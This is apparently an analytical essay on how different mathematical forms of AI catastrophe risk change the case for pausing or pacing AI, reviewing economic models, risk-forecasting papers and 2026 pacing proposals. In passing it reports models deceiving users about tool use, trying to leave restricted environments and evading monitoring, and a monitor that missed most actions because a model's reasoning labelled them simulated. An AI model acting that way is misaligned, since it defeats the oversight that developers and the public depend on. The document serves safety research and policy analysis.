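Surveys provide probabilities of catastrophe by some date, but these don't show how the risk is spread over time or how much of it reflects ignorance. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 2022 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate of the probability was about 10%. The survey doesn't provide a value for λ, so they assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive.

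Three people could all answer "10% over the next 20 years" and mean different things. After 20 safe years, they would disagree about the next 20:

| What the person believes | Risk in the following 20 years |
|---|---|
| A known hazard of 0.53% a year | 10% |
| Even odds of no hazard or 1.1% a year | 9% |
| A 10% chance of a flaw that is certain to kill everyone within 20 years | 0% |

The person in the last row should want to test systems thoroughly before anyone uses them, since a good test could remove the whole risk. The person in the first row would gain nothing from testing whether the systems are dangerous, because that person already takes the answer as known. A survey could separate these views by also asking how much 20 safe years would change the respondent's estimate.

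### From test results to risk estimates

Several groups have tried to turn test results into forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including some misaligned actions such as deceiving users about the use of tools. Because the conversations were real, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in ordinary use.

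Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for the newest model was too low by a factor of 21, for a behaviour that occurred 35 times in 100,000 conversations. On average, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were better for most behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

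This does measure misalignment, but only the common, mild kind. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have had only a 12% chance of appearing in that sample, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

Other research tries to estimate how likely such rare events are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small evaluations to forecast misaligned choices that appear only at the scale of deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for a general way to estimate the probability of increasingly severe behaviour for a stated range of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the safe version produces harmful outputs. It acknowledges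 that a strong enough misaligned system could behave harmfully without being detected. Forecasts from small evaluations would also miss a system that waits for an opportunity, because it doesn't produce a small, steady rate of failures to extrapolate from.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) addresses misalignment more directly. It tests whether a loss-of-control score predicts failures in contained scenarios, in which models pursue misaligned goals and try to evade monitoring. The scenarios stand in for real losses of control, which researchers can't safely observe. Such a score can rank models but doesn't give a yearly probability of catastrophe.

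The methods that do produce yearly figures come from older industries. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers in nuclear power and aerospace trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for AI developers and regulators that combines the assessed risks into a report card. Its estimates are bands that span orders of magnitude.

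In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. Experts first estimate these numbers without AI, then estimate how they would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. For instance, if 50 groups each made two attempts a year and each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a year would be 63%.

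Murray and colleagues intend the method for loss of control as well, but they have applied it only to cyberattacks by people. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also covers misuse, as does the earlier *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which relied on a cybersecurity benchmark. None of this work estimates a hazard from misalignment.

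Extending Murray and colleagues' method to misalignment would take more than new numbers. Experts estimating misuse risk can start from attacks that people already carry out without AI, but misalignment has no such baseline because the attacker is the AI system. The number of attempts also depends on the system's goals, which researchers are still trying to discover. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme outcomes, and that such risks need separate models.

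Some of the data needed to estimate the risk already exist. Anthropic's assessment reports how often models try to leave a restricted environment and how well the company's monitors would have caught the incidents. A nuclear engineer would combine figures like these to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. For example, if three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three.

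But an AI system's own reasoning can defeat several safeguards at once. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. If the same argument defeated all three safeguards, one dangerous action in ten would get through.

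## The same risk under each representation

A fair comparison of the forms holds the decision-maker's values fixed and changes only when the danger arrives and what makes it grow.

### One planner, several forms of risk

Growiec and Prettner make this comparison in the welfare part of their paper, which they revised in April 2026. Their planner chooses between a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year and nothing threatens humanity, and a world where AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year. Risk aversion (γ) is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Under those values, the planner accepts AI in these cases:

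- Extinction is certain, but at least 196 years away.
- The one-time risk at the moment of takeover is below 0.28%.
- The chance of a flaw that kills everyone after 50 years is below 1.2%, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk.
- The yearly hazard levels off at no more than 0.009%.

If the hazard instead keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, they report that the planner never accepts AI.

The four limits in the list all represent the same maximum expected loss. The planner values everything AI-driven growth adds at about 0.28% of the discounted future, so it will accept an expected loss of at most that share. At a 3% discount rate, the years after year 196 make up e^(-0.03 × 196), or 0.28%, of the future's value. The years after year 50 make up 22%, and a 1.2% chance of losing them is an expected loss of close to 0.28%. A hazard of 0.009% a year reduces the future's value by roughly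 the same share.

Humanity's prospects differ enormously between these cases:

| Highest risk the planner accepts | Chance of lasting survival | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% at takeover | 99.7% | – |
| 1.2% after 50 years | 98.8% | – |
| Certain extinction at a fixed date | none | 196 years |
| 0.009% a year | none | about 11,400 years |

Someone who cared only about whether humanity survives would not treat these four forms as equally bad. The discount rate makes them equal, so the comparison depends on a value assumption even though it holds values fixed.

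The "never" can't be literally true, because as the link between consumption and danger weakens, the AI world approaches one with fast growth and no risk, which the planner prefers. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge in their table that the planner would accept a link too weak for their numerical search to detect. Solving their equation directly gives a threshold of about 0.000004 for ε, the strength of the link. At that value, the hazard would start at 0.004% a year and rise by about 0.0001 percentage points annually, and humanity would last around 1,100 years on average. Nobody could show that a real system was that safe, so the practical verdict stands, but the planner applies much the same 0.28% limit as before. AI is hard to accept under this form because growth increases the danger, which keeps rising after extra consumption has almost stopped adding to wellbeing.

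This result depends heavily on the assumption that the world without AI is perfectly safe. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI might lower other extinction risks, for instance by designing vaccines, or raise them. Suppose the world without AI faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from Stern, and a successful AI would remove it. The acceptable one-time risk then rises from 0.28% to 3.5%, because removing the yearly risk is worth more than ten times as much to this planner as all the extra growth.

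### Changing the values

Setting γ to 1 changes nearly every answer. The middle column below comes from Growiec and Prettner's tables, except for the last entry, which converts their ε into a starting hazard. The right-hand column keeps γ at 1.5 but replaces their value of life with Jones's six years of consumption. The figures in that column are new calculations, not results from either paper.

| Form of the risk | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5, Jones's value of life |
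|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction, earliest acceptable date | 196 years | 42 years | 63 years |
| One-time risk at takeover | 0.28% | 45% | 16% |
| Failure after 50 years | 1.2% | any | 68% |
| Roughly constant yearly hazard | 0.009% | 1.7% | 0.54% |
| Hazard rising with log consumption, starting level | 0.004% | 0.9% | 0.14% |

A planner with γ = 1 who accepts certain extinction after 42 years will also accept it after 50, so the middle column has no limit in the third row. The left-hand column is a poor guide to how cautious people should be, because it depends on Growiec and Prettner's extremely high value of life.

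The right-hand column shows the effect of form most clearly. With the same values and growth rate, a 20-year p(doom) of 10% leads the planner to accept AI under two forms of risk and refuse it under the third. If the risk is a one-time risk at takeover, it is well below the 16% limit, and the planner accepts. If it is spread evenly, the hazard is 0.53% a year, and the planner barely accepts. If the hazard rises with log consumption, it has to start at about 0.25% a year to add up to 10% after 20 years, and the planner refuses.

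The effect of patience also depends on how the risk is represented. If the discount rate falls from 3% to 1%, the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years to 613, because a patient planner gives more weight to the distant future that extinction would eliminate. With an immediate risk and log utility (γ = 1), the same change raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 69%. Extinction now would eliminate the whole future under any discount rate, but the gap between 30% and 1.75% growth widens forever, so the gamble becomes more attractive as the planner gives more weight to later centuries.

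Growiec and Prettner describe this second effect as if it were general, but their table shows that it depends on log utility. At γ = 1.5, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% reduces the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.22%. This is because wellbeing has a ceiling and eventually gets close to it with or without AI, so patience mostly gives more weight to years in which AI makes little difference.

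Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% immediate risk plus a 1% risk of failure after 50 years, the planner would give up about 25%. These figures are for complete safety, which is not available. A safety budget depends on how much risk each dollar removes, as in Jones's spending model, so a planner who would pay 87.5% for complete safety might rightly pay very little for a programme that barely works. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal", but while their figures show that the stakes could justify far more spending, they don't show that the spending would succeed.

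### Slowing down by five years

Governments are more likely to face a choice about whether to slow AI down than whether to accept or refuse it. The figures below are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the models. Each representation starts with a 10% risk over 20 years (a cumulative hazard of 0.105), and a slowdown then adds five years to development.

| Form | Calculation | Risk after the slowdown |
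|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch risk | 10% whenever the launch happens | 10% |
| Launch risk that falls by 10% a year | 10% × 0.9^5 | 5.9% |
| Yearly rate, with 15 years of exposure instead of 20 | 1 - e^(-0.105 × 15/20) | 7.6% |
| State risk, with 25 years at the dangerous levels instead of 20 | 1 - e^(-0.105 × 25/20) | 12.3% |
| Race against an exponentially distributed solution time | 0.1^(25/20) | 5.6% |

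In the last row, an unsolved alignment problem has the same chance of being solved each year. If it has a 10% chance of still being unsolved after 20 years, that yearly chance is 10.9%, and the problem has a 5.6% chance of still being unsolved after 25 years.

So one slowdown, applied to one p(doom), nearly halves the risk in two forms and raises it by almost a quarter in another.

The yearly rate and state risk use the same hazard, 0.53% a year, and differ only in when it applies. Under the yearly rate, the danger comes from using advanced AI, so the hazard starts when the AI arrives. Under state risk, the danger comes from being stuck at a dangerous stage of technology, so the hazard ends when the AI arrives and the world becomes safer. Over 25 years, a five-year delay therefore cuts the yearly-rate risk from 12.3% to 10%, because exposure falls from 25 years to 20. The same delay raises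 state risk from 10% to 12.3%, because exposure rises from 20 years to 25.

Under a yearly rate, the benefit of a delay also shrinks as the period grows. Over a century, a five-year delay lowers the total risk only from 41% to 39%, because the yearly risk still applies to the other 95 years.

Representing misalignment as a race or as a falling launch risk gives similar answers here partly by coincidence. In the race, a higher p(doom) implies that safety solutions arrive more slowly. The same slowdown would reduce a 50% risk to 42% in the race, but to 30% if the launch risk fell by 10% a year.

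Three other forms need an extra assumption:

- *Transition risk.* If the hazard rises with the square of the speed (ζ = 2), the slowdown lowers the risk to 8.1%. If it rises only in proportion (ζ = 1), the risk stays at 10%.
- *Competing developers.* In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with full information and maximum enmity, a leader with a capability lead of 0.9 takes a 10% risk. Slowing every team equally changes nothing. If only the leader slows down and its lead shrinks to 0.8, the risk doubles to 20%.
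- *An unknown fact.* If there is a 10% chance that the technology is fatally flawed, five idle years leave it at 10%. If researchers use the time to develop a test that catches half of all such flaws, and people obey the result, the risk falls to 5%.

With the values from the GATE example, where consumption rises tenfold after a safe launch and the discount rate is 5%, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% launch risk to below about 7.4%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the risk falls to 5.9%, but not if the risk is fixed. The planner's values are the same in both cases, so two people who share the same ethical views could still disagree about the slowdown because they model launch risk differently.

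### What each form implies

The table shows the advice that follows from each form on its own. The last row gives the conclusions that hold in every form that includes a risk.

| Form | Pausing | Speeding up | Safety spending | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Only costs | Only helps | Pointless | Pointless |
| Fixed launch risk | Postpones the danger and the benefit | Brings both forward | No effect | Useful only for deciding whether to launch at all |
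| Launch risk that falls with time | Helps until the yearly gain in safety no longer covers the cost | Riskier launch | Helps if it makes the risk fall faster | Helps if results can move the date |
| Level set by one planner | Helps if safety work continues | Less time for safety work | Lowers risk, with diminishing returns | Shows which work lowers the risk |
| Level set by rivals | Helps if it binds them all | Depends on who gets ahead | Rivals may turn it into speed | Publishing results can calm the race or intensify it |
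| Yearly rate while AI is in use | Fewer years of exposure by a given date | Earlier exposure | Helps if it lowers the rate | Helps if it identifies systems to switch off |
| State risk | Prolongs the danger | Shortens the danger if protection keeps up | Lowers the danger at each level | Same as spending |
| Transition risk, ζ above 1 | Slowing down makes each step safer | Makes each step more dangerous | Lowers the danger of each step | Makes use of the extra time |
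| Threshold | Helps by the chance that a solution arrives meanwhile | Less time to find one | May do nothing until it is enough | Shows whether researchers are ready |
| Unknown fact | Helps if evidence arrives | Helps only if early harm is visible and reversible | Best spent on better tests | Can remove most of the risk |
| Survives in every form | A pause in which nobody learns or builds anything doesn't make the eventual launch safer | None | Never raises the risk, unless rivals respond by going faster | Worth nothing if the result can't change what people do |

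The conclusions that hold under each representation rule out some policies, such as a moratorium that also shuts down safety research or an evaluation that a company can ignore. They don't determine how long a useful pause should last or how much to spend.

Whether acceleration is safer or more dangerous depends on how a model represents risk. Acceleration improves safety under state risk, reduces it under transition risk with ζ above 1, and has no effect on a fixed launch risk.

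### Current proposals to pace AI

In late 2026 the policy debate moved from pausing AI to "pacing" it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses the word to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. It was written after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Few of the proposals state what form of risk they assume, but readers can usually infer it.

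Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it was always a mistake to see AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. In a model with a fixed launch risk, the slowdown he wants would achieve nothing. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, which is the risk that race models represent. His position makes sense if slowing down makes each step safer and rivals don't use the time to catch up.

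The second condition is harder for a single country to meet. Lifland and colleagues argue that pacing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If that is right, the leader's margin shrinks by less than the slowdown, and the doubling of risk in the example above is too pessimistic. How much less is an empirical question, and the race models take the answer as an input.

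AP (2026) reported in November that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Doubling the pace nearly doubles the risk of each step if ζ is 2, but roughly halves it if all the risk is state risk.

#### Limits on training loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. One measure for the limits would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and is generally lower for stronger models.

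The threshold model can be turned into a rule that developers keep capability below a limit until alignment reaches a set milestone, instead of delaying capability by a fixed number of years. In the illustration, capability arrives before alignment 10% of the time. If developers kept to the limit, and the milestone falsely indicated readiness in one in five of those cases, the risk would fall to 2%, compared with 5.6% under a fixed five-year delay. This advantage depends on choosing a milestone that reliably indicates readiness and a limit that developers can't get around.

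Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, doubt the second part. Perplexity is another way to express loss. They analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judge it good but weaker than other ways of pacing. One of their worries is that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would have high perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

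Anthropic's response came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports the aim of shared limits and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, sets them out:

1. Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
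2. Developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

The third drawback could cancel the benefit. Suppose ζ is 2 and a limit stretches 20 years of development to 25, which lowers the risk from 10% to 8.1%. If the shift to reinforcement learning made each step 25% more dangerous, the risk would return to 10%. Kaplan has some evidence for this concern, since Anthropic found that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. No one has measured how much more dangerous the shift would make each step.

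Kaplan would track three other measures alongside loss, each suited to a different form of risk. A model's overall capability after training shows the level of technology, which matters for state risk and for thresholds. How much AI accelerates AI research shows the speed of development, which matters for transition risk. A model's ability to evade monitoring affects how far anyone can trust the tests, which matters most if misalignment is an unknown fact. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports similar figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A regulator with all these numbers could tell how fast development was going, but would still need a model to convert speed into risk.

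#### Moving computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by changing how companies use their chips. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies would log their workloads, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic method of checking would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

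If progress were proportional to the computing power spent on research, development would run at 30% of its former speed. That probably overstates the slowdown, because research usually has diminishing returns, but it shows what is at stake in the choice of form. A step that carries a 10% risk at full speed would carry:

- 3% if the danger is transition risk with ζ = 2
- 10% if it is transition risk with ζ = 1
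- 29% if it is state risk and protection improves only as technology advances

The plan also increases the use of existing systems. Customers get 51% of the computing power with pacing and at most 34% without it, because everything except capability research has to share that 34%. This extra use cancels part of the gain from slower research if the danger rises with the amount of use. If the danger comes mainly from training more capable systems, the extra use adds little danger and makes the slowdown more bearable for companies.

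#### The SAFE AI Act

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

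The draft doesn't rely on one form of risk. Its main provisions help in different circumstances:

| Provision | Where it helps most | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs | Transition risk that rises steeply with speed | State risk |
| Required levels of human oversight | Chains in which AI has to take over key decisions | Harm from systems that people control |
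| Government evaluators inside companies | An unknown fact that tests can reveal | Systems that recognise tests |
| Power to block a dangerous release | Launch risk that falls while developers wait | Launch risk that no work can lower |
| Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Care that developers choose, for harms short of catastrophe | Extinction, after which nobody can sue |

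The draft's breadth makes it less of a gamble than a speed limit alone when nobody knows which form is right. Its evaluators would test models before companies deploy them internally as well as before release, whereas the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, centres on approval before release. That timing suits a model with a single public launch, but a system that does AI research inside a company could become dangerous before anyone asks to release it.

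Timing is the draft's weakest point. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If launch risk falls by 10% a year and the launch is 20 years away, an 18-month delay hardly matters. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the entire takeoff lasts 18 months, so the speed limits and evaluators might not be in place until after the takeoff they were meant to govern. Until those measures start, the draft would rely on emergency orders, which an official can use in time only if misalignment becomes apparent before it does irreversible harm.
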